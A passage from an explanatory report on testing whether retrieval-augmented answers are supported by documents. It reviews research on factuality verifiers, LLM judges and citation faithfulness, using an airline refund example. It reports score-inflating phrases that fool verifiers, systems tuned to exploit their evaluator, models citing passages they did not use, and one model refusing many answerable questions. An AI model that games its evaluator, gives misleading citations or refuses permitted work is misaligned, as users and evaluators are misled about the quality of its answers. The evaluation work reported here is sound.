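The result only partly carries over to document systems. The scorers compared each answer with a reference answer of 250 to 700 characters, which contained all the evidence and nothing else. The Ragas metric used was "factual correctness", not "faithfulness", which checks answers against retrieved passages. A verifier with a real corpus has to find the evidence, combine documents, and notice that D2 replaces D1, none of which this experiment tested. The finding that a claim-based score tracks the number of errors better than a single grade probably does carry over, since it follows from how the scores work. The experiment provides little evidence about an LLM judge that checks one claim at a time, which is how most document systems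 use one.

Gharsallah and colleagues acknowledge that their only harmless edit was the paraphrase at A0, so a metric could do well on their test and still react to rewording. In one earlier test of this kind that they review, LLM judges missed the drop in quality in more than half of the cases on average. In another, ROUGE, an old formula based on word overlap, sometimes gave the more damaged summary the higher score.

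### What moves a score besides support

In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) also tested harmless edits, using six methods that score a summary against its source. QuestEval generates questions and compares the answers, and SummaC uses an entailment model. UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck are models trained for the task, and the sixth method prompts GPT-4o mini for a score.

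They first tested how well superficial features could predict the human labels by training a very small neural network on features such as the share of word pairs and names that a summary has in common with its source, the share of new words, and the ratio of the two texts' lengths. They called a summary easy if the network classified it confidently and correctly, and hard if the network was confident but wrong. All six methods did worse on the hard summaries. The drop was sharp for QuestEval and SummaC, and smaller for UniEval, MiniCheck and GPT-4o mini.

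This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the methods rely partly on surface cues. If a human label is wrong, the network may be confident and correct but still be counted as wrong, so mislabelled examples will tend to collect in the hard group. Every good verifier would look worse there. Seo and colleagues found enough bad labels in similar datasets to make this a real concern.

Ramprasad and Wallace took summaries in which people had found an error and made the smallest edit that fixed it. They also had a language model rewrite the summaries without changing the meaning, for example by using synonyms, simpler sentences or a different order. A good score should rise after the correction and barely change after the rewrite.

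Only GPT-4o mini consistently behaved this way. QuestEval's scores did not rise meaningfully after corrections. MiniCheck and UniEval often lowered a summary's score for a harmless negation. One such edit changed "The author mistakenly believed their ACT test was on a certain day" to say that the author "did not realize" the test was on another day. For the airline, "You can't file after 60 days" might therefore score lower than "You must file within 60 days".

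Four of the six methods also gave higher scores when the rewrite added an irrelevant sentence from the source, partly because of the padding effect. The increase was often as large as the one from fixing the error.

### Empty phrases that raise the score

Ramprasad and Wallace then tried to raise scores without adding any content. They looked for word pairs that were unusually common in the highest-scoring summaries and found phrases such as "the document discusses". Adding this phrase, or a sentence asserting that the summary agrees with the document, raised a summary's scores on SummaC, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck by about 0.10 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. These gains were comparable to those from real corrections, and often larger than those from replacing a small summarising model with a much larger one, such as GPT-4.

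Some individual cases, which Ramprasad and Wallace chose for effect, are more dramatic:

| Method | Summary | Score before | Score with the added phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | Water has a "structural memory" | 0.005 | 0.49 |
| AlignScore | The UK release date of the PlayStation 4 | 0.33 | 0.76 |
| SummaC | The number of people in critical condition | 0.26 | 0.85 |

By itself, "The document discusses" scored 0.98 with MiniCheck, although it isn't even a sentence. GPT-4o mini's scores hardly moved.

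Splitting the answer into statements first should block most of this. A splitter that keeps only checkable statements would discard "The document discusses", so the verifier would receive only the claim about water. But the splitter may well keep "This answer is consistent with the airline's documents", because that statement can be true or false. The airline should add such a sentence to its test set and tell the splitter to drop statements that the answer itself is correct or supported by the documents. Otherwise, a developer could introduce one by accident by writing a system prompt that tells the model to reassure passengers that its answers come from official rules.

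### When the document contradicts what the judge knows

GPT-4o mini was the most robust of the six methods, but it had a weakness that matters more for document systems than for most others. Ramprasad and Wallace tested it on a dataset of factual claims from Wikipedia, each paired with a false variant and an altered document that supports the false variant. They compared GPT-4o mini's scores for supported and unsupported summaries, first with the true documents and then with the altered ones.

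The judge scored the unsupported summary above the supported one in 0.2% of cases when the documents were true, and in about 3% when the documents were altered and the unsupported summary was the true one. The average gap between the two scores was also significantly smaller with the altered documents.

The three percent figure counts only the cases in which the judge ranked the two summaries in the wrong order. A judge can rank the supported summary higher and still give the unsupported one a passing mark, and the narrower gap makes that more likely. However, GPT-4o mini is a small model from 2024, and stronger judges may follow the document more closely.

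The airline can repeat the experiment with the seven-day rule. Its staff write two versions of a test document, one with the real limit and one with a false limit of ten days, and check two claims against each:

| Limit in the test document | "EU law requires a refund within seven days" | "EU law requires a refund within ten days" |
|---|---|---|
| Seven days | Supported | Contradicted |
| Ten days | Contradicted | Supported |

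A judge that relies on its memory of EU law will get the first row right and the second row wrong. This directly tests discriminant validity, because in the second row, whether the answer is true differs from whether the documents support it. The test should include several facts that the judge is likely to know. An invented fact, such as the airline's own deadline, can't reveal the problem because the judge has no memory of it.

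### Long documents

*Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein, 2025) applied similar harmless edits to texts closer in length to a company's files. These were science fiction stories averaging about 5,200 tokens, European Court of Human Rights judgments averaging 14,400, and sets of computer science papers averaging 16,300. For each sentence of a summary, the researchers searched the source for the most similar sentences, scored the summary sentence against each one, with or without the sentences around it, and kept the highest score.

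Legal text caused the most trouble. AlignScore's scores fell sharply after paraphrasing, shortening and harmless negation, and scores from BARTScore, an older method, fell after nearly every edit. UniEval's scores fell after negation in all three collections. MiniCheck's scores were very stable except after negation, which affected them most in legal text. This was a larger version of MiniCheck than the one Ramprasad and Wallace had used. Contracts and policies are full of negations, so a firm that uses one of these small verifiers should test negation first.

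The amount of surrounding text made a large difference even though the summaries stayed the same:

| Method and source | Matching sentence only | One neighbour on each side | Two neighbours on each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore, court judgments | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| MiniCheck, court judgments | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| MiniCheck, stories | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| MiniCheck, research papers | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

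Mujahid and colleagues describe the higher scores as improvements, but nobody can be sure without human labels, because a larger window might also help wrong claims pass. For the stories, though, hired experts wrote the summaries and probably didn't get most of them wrong. Scores of 0.11 to 0.19 therefore suggest that the verifier rarely received the evidence it needed, since one short extract can't support a claim about a whole plot.

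The same doubt applies to another of their findings. In the stories and judgments, general claims that resembled many parts of the source received lower scores than specific ones. The researchers take this as a sign that the methods are less reliable on general claims. They may be right, but the source could also support those claims less well.

Since the study planted no errors, it measured only stability. A method that gave every summary a score of 0.5 would have looked perfectly stable. A test should pair each harmless edit with a damaging one, and in a long document some of the damaging edits should affect claims whose evidence lies in two distant places.

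### Does a faithfulness score really measure search quality?

In the doctoral thesis *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo (2026) argues that the Ragas faithfulness score fails a test of discriminant validity. Guo ran 500 questions through a RAG system under four conditions. The search results were either good or had their top document replaced, and the answers came from either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama 3 8B.

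| Average score | Good search, GPT-4o | Good search, Llama 3 | Worse search, GPT-4o | Worse search, Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ragas faithfulness | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| ARES context relevance | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.57 |

The faithfulness score drops by 17 points when the search gets worse and by 14 when the answering model does. Guo's thesis reports these drops as 19.3 and 15.9 percentage points, but those figures are relative changes. Guo reasons that faithfulness shouldn't respond this strongly to the search, because it is supposed to measure the answering step. ARES context relevance, by contrast, responds almost only to the search.

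But worse search results may actually make answers less faithful. Suppose the airline's search replaces D2 with a page about baggage. A careful model would answer that it can't find the deadline, but a less careful one would guess "You usually have a year", which the passages don't support. A perfect verifier would correctly lower the score. Models probably do guess like this, since many of the correct answers in Cho and Lee's study came without complete evidence.

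Guo's experiment can't distinguish this explanation from a faulty metric. That would require human labels for the claims in all four conditions, which the thesis doesn't report. If people also found a drop of about 17 points, the metric would be working, but if they found no drop, Guo would be right.

A cheaper test keeps the answer fixed, so that the model has no chance to behave differently. With the three-claim answer about the June flight, the airline could change only the passages:

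| Passages given to the verifier | Expected support rate | What a different result would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| D2 and D3 | 3 of 3 | The verifier misses clear support |
| D2, D3 and a page about baggage | 3 of 3 | Irrelevant text distracts the verifier |
| D3 and a page about baggage | 2 of 3 | The verifier approves claims without evidence |

If the score drops in the second row, it really does confuse support with the quality of the search results.

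Guo's figures do show that a faithfulness score can't reveal the cause of a problem. A weaker model lowered the score to 0.74 and a worse search lowered it to 0.71, so a developer who saw only one of those numbers couldn't tell which part to fix. Guo also proves, more generally, that no continuous score can give a different number to every combination of quality in two or more steps. In a small experiment, 9 of 11 practitioners who received separate scores for each step identified both faults that Guo had planted in a system, compared with 3 of 11 who received the usual Ragas scores and 4 of 10 who received no scores. The airline should therefore measure separately whether the search found the needed passages.

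### Systems tuned to their evaluator

All these tests assume that the system being evaluated is independent of the verifier. That assumption fails if developers build the verifier, or something like it, into the system.

The best-known demonstration, from TREC 2024, concerns the relevance of search results, not whether passages support an answer. The organisers rated passages for relevance with UMBRELA, a tool that prompts a language model, and had people rate some of them too. In *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues (2024) used each set of ratings to rank 77 submissions from 19 teams. The two rankings were so similar that they concluded UMBRELA could replace human assessors.

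Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, disagreed, citing a submission that one team had designed to exploit the automatic ratings. The team pooled the top 20 results from each of 15 searches and had GPT-4o grade them much as an evaluator would. It then ranked the passages mainly by comparing the best ones in pairs. The submission came fifth under the automatic ratings and 28th under the human ones. Thomas and colleagues describe it as using UMBRELA's own output, but Clarke and Dietz say the team used a different published prompt. A developer can therefore exploit an evaluator without knowing its exact instructions.

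Clarke and Dietz also simulated what would happen if every team reordered its results by UMBRELA's ratings. Among the top 60 systems, the agreement between the automatic and human rankings (Kendall's tau) fell from 0.84 to 0.63. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 under UMBRELA but only 0.68 to 0.72 under human ratings. The reordering generally did improve the results by human ratings, but by less than UMBRELA's scores indicated.

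Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) showed the same thing for support in *Insider Knowledge*. Their system writes reports with citations, and they added a filter that deleted every sentence that failed the evaluator's own citation check. In one track of TREC 2025, this raised the share of citations that the automatic evaluator accepted from 0.83 to 0.99. The different filtered versions all scored between 0.97 and 0.99, so the automatic check could no longer distinguish between them. In another track, where people checked the citations, the team's submissions ranged from 0.59 to 0.80. The two tracks had different tasks, so their scores aren't directly comparable.

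Deleting the claims a verifier rejects can make a system's answers more faithful, but scoring the result with the same verifier exaggerates the improvement. Suppose a system makes 100 claims, of which the documents support 80. The verifier approves 90% of the supported claims and wrongly approves 30% of the unsupported ones, so it passes 72 + 6 = 78 claims. If the system deletes the other 22 before it answers, the true support rate rises from 80% to 92%, because 72 of the remaining 78 claims are supported. The same verifier will report 100%, because it has already approved every remaining claim, including the six unsupported ones. The deletion also removes eight supported claims.

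Choosing among many prompts by the judge's score has a similar but milder effect. Dietz and colleagues also warn about lists of expected facts. When they gave their system the evaluator's list and filtered its output with the evaluator's prompts, the system scored 0.97 to 0.99 on every measure, including coverage.

They recommend blind evaluation, in which developers submit a system to a platform that hides the test material. Other possible safeguards are secret lists of facts, several differently worded judge prompts, and a judge model that developers can't use during development. Thomas and colleagues add that banning LLM judges wouldn't solve the problem, because any evaluator, including a person, could be made part of a system. When a score reaches its ceiling, they suggest improving the evaluation until it can separate systems again.

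Deleting unsupported claims before passengers see them is a good idea, and the airline shouldn't stop doing it to protect a score. It should use one verifier as the filter and a differently built one for the evaluation, and keep some of the test questions from the developers. Different verifiers can still miss the same errors, so after each major change people should label a fresh sample of the claims that the filter let through.

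## Correct answers without support, and supported answers that are wrong

A filter that deletes unsupported claims leaves two problems. The model may have taken a claim from its training data rather than from the documents, even if the documents support it. The documents may also support a claim that is wrong for the person asking.

Suppose the airline compares its system's answers with reference answers. One test question asks how soon a passenger will be refunded for a flight cancelled in June 2025. The reference answer is seven days, because the staff member who wrote it knows EU law. A model that answers "seven days" from memory gets the same full marks as one that found the answer in a document, so the comparison can't distinguish them.

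A support check catches the remembered answer only while the corpus contains nothing about payment times. If the airline adds "We pay refunds within seven days" to D3, the model can still answer from memory, but the claim now passes. If the airline later shortens the period to five days, the model may still answer seven.

### When overlap scores favour unsupported answers

LongEval, a shared test for search and answering systems, gave its 2026 entrants scientific questions, each with ten documents, some of them irrelevant. Michaels and Johnson (*DS@GT ARC at LongEval*, 2026) entered two systems built on the open model Gemma 4 31B, which received the best-matching extracts. They also entered answers from GPT-5.5 Thinking and Claude Opus 4.7 Thinking, which received the full documents.

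The organisers compared the answers with hidden reference answers, using ROUGE for shared wording and BERTScore for similar meaning. Separately, Michaels and Johnson had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split the answers into claims and check each claim against the documents.

| System | ROUGE | BERTScore | Support in the ten documents | Support in the cited documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 0.132 | 0.118 | 0.741 | 0.741 |
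| Gemma 4 with filters for extracts and citations | 0.126 | 0.076 | 0.784 | 0.758 |
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 0.188 | 0.227 | 0.559 | 0.417 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 Thinking | 0.169 | 0.157 | 0.553 | 0.528 |

The two frontier models lead on both overlap scores and come last on both support scores. Michaels and Johnson conclude that these models answered mostly from memory. They may be right, but they can't know because they didn't ask the questions without documents. They also used only 47 questions and a single judge that they hadn't compared with human labels. The judge may have missed support scattered across ten full papers, and the prompt asked for a synthesis, which is harder to match to a passage than a near-copy of an extract.

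Claude Opus 4.7 also covered 44% of the facts in the reference answers, compared with 21% and 15% for the Gemma systems. A team that looked only at the overlap scores would have picked a frontier model without knowing that the judge found support for only slightly more than half of its claims.

### Estimating truth and support separately

Some researchers wouldn't count the remembered seven-day rule as an error at all. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, argue that only false claims are hallucinations, whether or not the retrieved passages support them. Their method, FRANQ, first estimates whether the passages support a claim, then estimates its truth differently in each case:

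P(true) = P(supported) × P(true | supported) + P(unsupported) × P(true | unsupported)

The small verifier AlignScore provides P(supported). For long answers, P(true | supported) comes from the probability the model gave to the claim's words when it had the passages. P(true | unsupported) comes from the same calculation without the passages, on the assumption that an unsupported claim came from memory. Two of FRANQ's three versions use labelled claims to turn these raw values into better-calibrated probabilities.

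For the seven-day claim, with no document on payment times, the three estimates might be 0.05, 0.90 and 0.95. FRANQ gives 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.95. For an invented ten-day rule, the last estimate might be 0.10, which lowers the result to 0.14. FRANQ can therefore distinguish two claims that staff could not tell apart from the documents alone.

Fadeeva and colleagues compared methods for finding false claims in four small models' long answers to 76 questions. They scored the methods on two measures for each model, which gave eight comparisons. A version of FRANQ came first in seven, but the winning version changed from model to model, so a user wouldn't know in advance which to choose.

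Whether truth should outweigh support depends on the system's purpose. Putting truth first makes sense for a general assistant, but the airline has promised answers from its own rules. The airline could use P(supported) for its score and the truth estimate to decide which unsupported claims to fix first. Neither number shows where a supported claim came from. Finding that out takes an experiment on the answering model.

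### Asking without documents

A simple test is to ask the model the same question without the documents. If it still answers correctly, it could have answered from memory even when it had them. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation*, found that GPT-5 could answer 50%, 63% and 75% of the questions in three common benchmarks without documents. A weak search system can score well on such questions because the model doesn't need the documents to answer them.

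But a model that can produce a fact from memory may still take it from the passage. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, identified 220 claims whose key number Qwen2.5-7B could produce without documents. When they changed that number in the passages, the model followed the change in 191 cases and kept the original in 29. Among 205 claims whose number it couldn't produce without documents, it kept the original in six. The model relied on memory more often when it could produce the number without documents, but even then it usually used the passage.

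A correct answer without documents can also be a lucky guess, especially to a yes-or-no question, and a model that refuses to answer may still know the answer. In *From Crawled to Published* (2025), a model without documents got nothing right when the prompt didn't push it to guess, but got 67% right on one benchmark when asked for its best guess. The airline should ask the model for its best guess without documents, then report results separately for the questions it can answer that way and the questions it can't.

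### Using fictional documents

If the documents describe invented companies and people, the model can't have learned the facts in training. Liu and colleagues replaced the names in existing questions and passages with invented ones, and GPT-5's score without documents fell to between 1% and 14%. The remaining correct answers may be guesses or may follow from general knowledge.

GPT-5 also did worse on the altered questions when it was given the right passages. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that take several steps, it correctly answered 84% of the original questions and 43% of the altered ones. Memory may have helped it answer the original questions even when it had the passages. The replacements may also have damaged some questions, for instance by leaving a passage inconsistent. The scores don't distinguish between these explanations, so people need to check that the altered questions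 still make sense.

In *LIT-RAGBench*, Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues (2026) avoided this risk by writing new material about fictional entities. They wrote 54 questions in Japanese, each with at least eight passages, and discarded any question that a model could answer from its training. They then translated the set into English. The questions require a model to combine documents, calculate, read tables or recognise that two expressions mean the same thing. GPT-5 had the highest overall score, 87%, which also reflects how well it declined questions that lacked evidence.

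On a test with fictional questions, a correct answer has to come from the passages unless it is a guess. The test removes the effect of memory but doesn't measure how much a system uses memory elsewhere. An evaluator can estimate that by comparing scores on real and fictional questions of similar difficulty. A higher score on the real questions would suggest that memory helped, although the fictional ones may still be harder. Marking rules can also affect the result. In *LIT-RAGBench*, for example, some models lost marks for answering "500 MB" when the question asked for gigabytes.

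### Changing a fact in the documents

A more direct test makes the documents disagree with the model's memory. Abbas and colleagues did this with numbers, mostly years:

1. Find a number that appears in both the answer and the passages, but not in the question.
2. Replace it with a false one throughout the passages, including their titles.
3. Ask the question again. The false number points to the passages, and the original points to memory.

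One question was who played Snowman in *Smokey and the Bandit*. The edited passages dated the film to 1952, but the model still wrote 1977 and cited three of those passages.

Across six open models, the share of claims with a clear result that came from memory ranged from 1.2% for the smallest Qwen2.5 model (0.5 billion parameters) to 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. The largest Qwen2.5 model (14 billion parameters) had a rate of 13.3%. These models are small and old by late 2026, and the study doesn't show how current frontier models behave.

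A model can also repeat the original number because it still appears somewhere in the text the model is given. The researchers' first version of the test changed the passages but not their titles, so a passage called "2016 Summer Olympics" could reveal the real year. After they fixed this, the rate at which Qwen2.5-7B repeated the original number fell from 18.7% to 8.2%.

The model may also have processed the false year and rejected it as absurd. Qwen2.5-7B kept the original year in 4.6% of cases when the false one was two to five years off, and in 16.3% when it was 120 to 200 years off. If the passages date the start of the Seljuk Empire to 1866, a model can reject that date without ignoring the passages. In about a quarter of all its cases, the 14-billion-parameter model gave a more useful answer, repeating the false year with a warning that it looked wrong.

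The airline should therefore make small, plausible edits, such as changing a seven-day limit to ten days in every test document that mentions it. The edited facts must be ones the model is likely to know, as in the test of the judge's memory.

Abbas and colleagues also tried to find the remembered claims with an entailment model, expecting them to have less support. Given one remembered claim and one from the passages, the entailment model picked out the remembered one about half the time, no better than guessing. The researchers call this failure structural, because a language model that answers from memory will cite a passage that agrees with its answer.

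That explanation doesn't fit the researchers' own experiment. They had replaced the remembered numbers in the documents, so none of the passages cited for Qwen2.5-7B's 35 remembered claims contained the remembered number. A good verifier should have rejected these claims, but the entailment model failed to detect a wrong number when the passage was on the right subject. Three other entailment models did little better, and the researchers didn't test an LLM judge. The structural argument does hold for unedited documents. If D3 contains the answer "seven days", even a perfect verifier can't determine whether the model got it from there.

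### Removing the supporting passage

An evaluator can also remove the passage that contains the answer. If the model still answers correctly, the answer probably came from its memory. But the model may have guessed, or another passage may contain the same fact, which is common in company files.

Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026), in *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, collected one web document for each of 1,000 factual questions and found that the corpus was accidentally missing the answers to 18 of them. They asked three commercial systems each of these 18 questions three times.

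| System | Missing-answer trials answered (of 54) | Of those, correct | Correct on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 53 | 33 | 96.8% |
| OpenAI | 12 | 6 | 94.8% |
| CustomGPT.ai | 9 | 6 | 86.6% |

Gemini ranks first when answers are compared with reference answers, although it almost never declined a question that the documents couldn't answer. Its 33 correct answers probably came from memory, and the 20 wrong ones could be misremembered or invented. Eighteen questions are too few to separate OpenAI from CustomGPT.ai, but the gap between these two and Gemini is too large to be chance. CustomGPT.ai employs Do Rosario and colleagues, and its product was the only one of the three without an instruction to decline when the documents lacked an answer.

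Itai and colleagues removed the supporting passages from their 54 fictional questions, so a model that still answered was usually making up the answer. Claude Sonnet 4 was the best at declining questions without adequate evidence. It correctly declined 95% of them in Japanese and 97% in English, but it also declined 15% of the answerable questions in Japanese and 37% in English. A removal test needs to include the answerable versions too, or a system that refuses every question will get a perfect score. With only 54 questions, each one is worth almost two percentage points.

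Removing a passage shows what a model does when the documents have a gap. The model might still rely on the passage whenever it is present, and only changing a fact in the passage can show whether it does.

### Citations that follow four words

Wallat and colleagues tested whether a citation shows where a claim came from, using Command R+, which Cohere trained to answer with citations. After the model had answered, they copied a short cited phrase into another document and asked again. The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when they had chosen it at random, compared with 57% for documents the model had judged relevant but hadn't cited and 55% for documents it had cited for something else.

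One study uses the term "post-rationalization" for cases where a model answers first and then looks for a document with matching words. It found that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful. But the study had no control run, so its results don't show how often the model would have cited those documents anyway.

Khan and Bhuyan described a citation test in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (September 2026). They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a question with five passages and required exactly one citation per sentence. From a sentence in the answer, they took the longest run of four consecutive words, by character count, and added it to the end of a passage the model hadn't cited. They then asked the question again and counted the cases in which the matching sentence in the new answer cited the altered passage.

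The control used the same prompt without the four words. Its rate for this test is zero by design, because removing the words restores the original prompt and the model, which ran without randomness, repeats its original answer.

| Dataset | Source of passages | Sentences whose citation moved | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | Wikipedia | 52 of 371 | 14.0% |
| QAMPARI | Wikipedia | 29 of 319 | 9.1% |
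| HAGRID | Wikipedia | 64 of 433 | 14.8% |
| RAGTruth | Web pages | 25 of 864 | 2.9% |

The control made a large difference in another version, where the researchers planted the words in a passage that the model had already cited for a different sentence. The new answers cited that passage somewhere in 79% to 90% of cases, but the control rate was 100%, so these figures don't show that the planted words caused the citations. Wallat and colleagues' 55% comes from the same kind of document, so it may include some citations that the planted phrase didn't cause.

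Other differences could explain why 57% is so much higher than 14%. The two studies used different models. Wallat and colleagues also let theirs cite several documents for one phrase, so it could cite the altered document alongside the real source, while Khan and Bhuyan's model had to choose one.

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other teams had trained from the same Qwen model, using reinforcement learning that mainly rewarded correct final answers. The agents' citations were no more faithful. In 12 comparisons with the original model, the rate changed by between −1.6 and +4.3 percentage points. The only statistically significant change was an increase of 3.0 points, for the agent R-Search on RAGTruth. The study had an 80% chance of detecting a change of about seven points, so it could have missed a smaller improvement. The agents were also given five fixed passages instead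 of being allowed to run their own searches.

This result makes sense because an agent could cite the wrong passage and still earn the full reward.

### Unused passages or easily moved citations?

In one of Khan and Bhuyan's examples, the model correctly names Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cites an article about Ledger. When the researchers add "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gives the same answer but cites the cartoon, even though the Ledger article is still in the prompt.

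This shows that the citation is unreliable, but not that the answer came from memory. The model could have used the Ledger article both times and then picked a citation by matching words. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that a model citing the cartoon passage may only be following the instruction to answer from the passages, since the planted words do appear there. They didn't check the affected answers by hand to see how often this applied.

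Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, studied what leads Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to start a citation. They ran the model on the same question with a relevant and an irrelevant document, copied internal values from one run to the other, and measured whether a citation became more likely. The decision depended heavily on whether a name such as "Uganda" appeared in both the document and the question. The model's internal representation of the answer was not among the strongest factors.

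They conclude that a model can produce the citation through a separate process that runs alongside answering. Their evidence comes from one model and mostly from very short documents, but it fits the view that citations are easily moved. The 14.0% is therefore best read as the rate at which four planted words moved a citation on NQ, not as the share of answers that came from memory.

To test whether a model used a cited passage, evaluators need to change the fact in that passage and in any other that repeats it. Abbas and colleagues did this and found that a citation is weak evidence of where a claim came from. In their four larger models, 89% to 100% of the claims recalled from memory had citations, about the same as for claims from the passages.

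### Does the source matter once a claim is supported?

There is a good case that it doesn't matter whether the model took an answer from the documents or already knew it, as long as the documents support it. Lawyers often know a rule and look up the reference afterwards, and nobody objects if the reference is right. A passenger who opens D3 and finds the original card mentioned there has all the evidence needed for the claim. Testing for the source also requires extra runs, which might be better used to find unsupported claims.

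Wallat and colleagues argue that it does matter, because readers take a citation as a description of how the system reached its answer and trust the system accordingly. It also matters in practice because a model that starts from a remembered answer may pick the document that agrees with it and ignore the one that doesn't. If an old copy of the airline's website was in its training data, the model might remember 90 days, cite D1 and ignore D2.

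Knowing where the model got an answer adds almost nothing once someone has checked that answer against the whole corpus. The source matters when the airline uses today's score to predict how the system will behave on unchecked questions or after its documents change. A few dozen questions with altered facts should be enough to show whether this is a serious problem.

### Supported but wrong

A model can also follow its documents perfectly and still give a wrong answer. If the search returns only D1, the model answers 90 days. A June passenger who trusts that answer and files on day 75 is 15 days late under D2. *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (2026), a test built on company documents, includes questions where a newer document invalidates facts in an older one.

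But the newest document isn't always the right one. *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG* (2026) tests systems on questions about French tax law, where the average article has about four versions and the one on tax-exempt income has 94. When the law had changed since the date in question, a system with only the current versions answered 2.7% of questions correctly, no better than the model without documents, because the right versions weren't in its corpus. Similarly, if the airline deleted D1, a passenger whose flight was cancelled in January 2025 would be told "60 days". That answer would pass a check against the entire remaining corpus, even though the passenger had 90.

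Partial retrieval causes errors in counts and lists. Suppose four notices each announce a different suspended route, and the search finds only three of them. The answer "The airline has suspended three routes" is consistent with all the retrieved documents available to the model and the verifier, but it is wrong. *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* tests for such errors by spreading the facts needed for one answer across several documents.

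An answer can also mislead by leaving out a condition. Suppose a passenger asks, "How long do I have to claim?" without saying when the flight was cancelled. The full answer is 90 days for flights cancelled before March 2025 and 60 days for later ones. If the model writes only "You have 90 days", a verifier that checks the answer against D1 will approve it. According to *Interpretation Gaps in LLM-Assisted Comprehension of Privacy Documents* (2025), answers about privacy policies can omit how long a company keeps data, or when it shares that data, and still look complete.

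Some judges are instructed to ignore omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) prints the prompt of a deployed judge that checked AI-written clinical notes. The prompt includes an instruction not to flag information that was in the conversation but missing from the note. This rule is reasonable for measuring support, but because of it the airline needs a coverage list that has each condition as a separate fact.

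Finally, the document itself can be wrong. Fadeeva and colleagues simulated this by having GPT-4o insert plausible errors into half of the retrieved passages. They scored how well several methods detected a small Llama model's wrong answers, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. AlignScore's estimate of how well the passages supported an answer scored −0.03, about the same as chance. The probability the model assigned to its answer when it wasn't shown the passages scored 0.41. A model's memory can therefore help detect errors in the documents, even though a system restricted to those documents shouldn't answer from memory.

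### Which check catches which case

| Case | What can catch it | What misses it |
|---|---|---|
| The model remembers the seven-day rule, and no document mentions payment times | Support against the passages or the corpus | A reference answer of seven days |
| The model remembers the rule, and D3 now contains it too | Changing seven days to ten in a test copy | Reference answers and all support checks |
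| "You have 90 days" for the June flight, with only D1 retrieved | A reference answer; support against the corpus | Support against the passages |
| "You have 60 days" for a January 2025 flight, after the airline deleted D1 | A reference answer by someone who knows the old rule | All support checks |
| "Three suspended routes", with one notice not retrieved | A reference answer; support against the corpus, if the verifier finds all four notices | Support against the passages |
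| "You have 90 days", without the condition about March 2025 | A coverage list that includes the condition | A verifier that compares the claim only with D1 |
| "After 60 days you have no right to a refund" | A reference answer based on EU law | All support checks; a reference answer based on D2 |
| A true claim about the original card that cites D1 | Support against the cited document alone | A reference answer; support against all passages |
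| A citation of D3 that the model chose by matching words | Planting the same words in another passage | All support checks |

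## Correcting for verifier errors and stating the uncertainty

Most of these checks rely on a verifier, which lowers the support rate when it rejects supported claims and raises it when it approves unsupported ones. If people have labelled enough claims to measure how often each error happens, the airline can estimate the true support rate from the observed one.

### The correction formula

Let θ be the true support rate. The verifier approves a share of the supported claims equal to its sensitivity. It also wrongly approves some unsupported claims, a share equal to 1 − specificity. So

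observed rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for θ gives

true support rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges.

Suppose the airline tests two systems and the verifier approves 84% of the claims from each. On the first system's answers, the verifier has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70. The true rate of supported claims is then (0.84 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.54/0.60, or 90%. On the second system's answers, the sensitivity is 0.85 and the specificity is 0.80, which gives 0.64/0.65, or about 98%. The first system therefore makes about ten unsupported claims per hundred, and the second makes about two.

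The two kinds of error cancel out at one support rate. For the verifier with 0.90 and 0.70, that rate is 75%, because it wrongly rejects 7.5 of every 75 supported claims and wrongly approves 7.5 of every 25 unsupported ones. The raw score is too low when the true rate is above 75% and too high when it is below. The raw score also understates differences in the true rate. A ten-point rise in the true rate raises the raw score by only six points, because the denominator of the formula is 0.60.

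This denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that guesses. When J is small, dividing by it magnifies every error in the other numbers. The formula can also return impossible values, such as a true rate of 108% when the sensitivity is 0.85, the specificity is 0.80 and the observed rate is 90%. Software usually cuts such values to 100%, but they are a sign that chance or wrong error rates have affected the result.

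### When unsupported claims are rare

A verifier that is good enough to estimate a rate can still be a poor guide to individual claims. Suppose 50 of 1,000 claims are unsupported, and the verifier catches 70% of them but also wrongly flags 10% of the 950 supported claims. It raises 35 correct flags and 95 false ones, so only 27% of its flags are correct.

If 200 of the 1,000 claims were unsupported, the same verifier would raise 220 flags, and 140 of them (64%) would be right. This percentage is higher only because there are more errors to find, so as the airline improves its system, its staff should expect a larger share of the flags to be false alarms.

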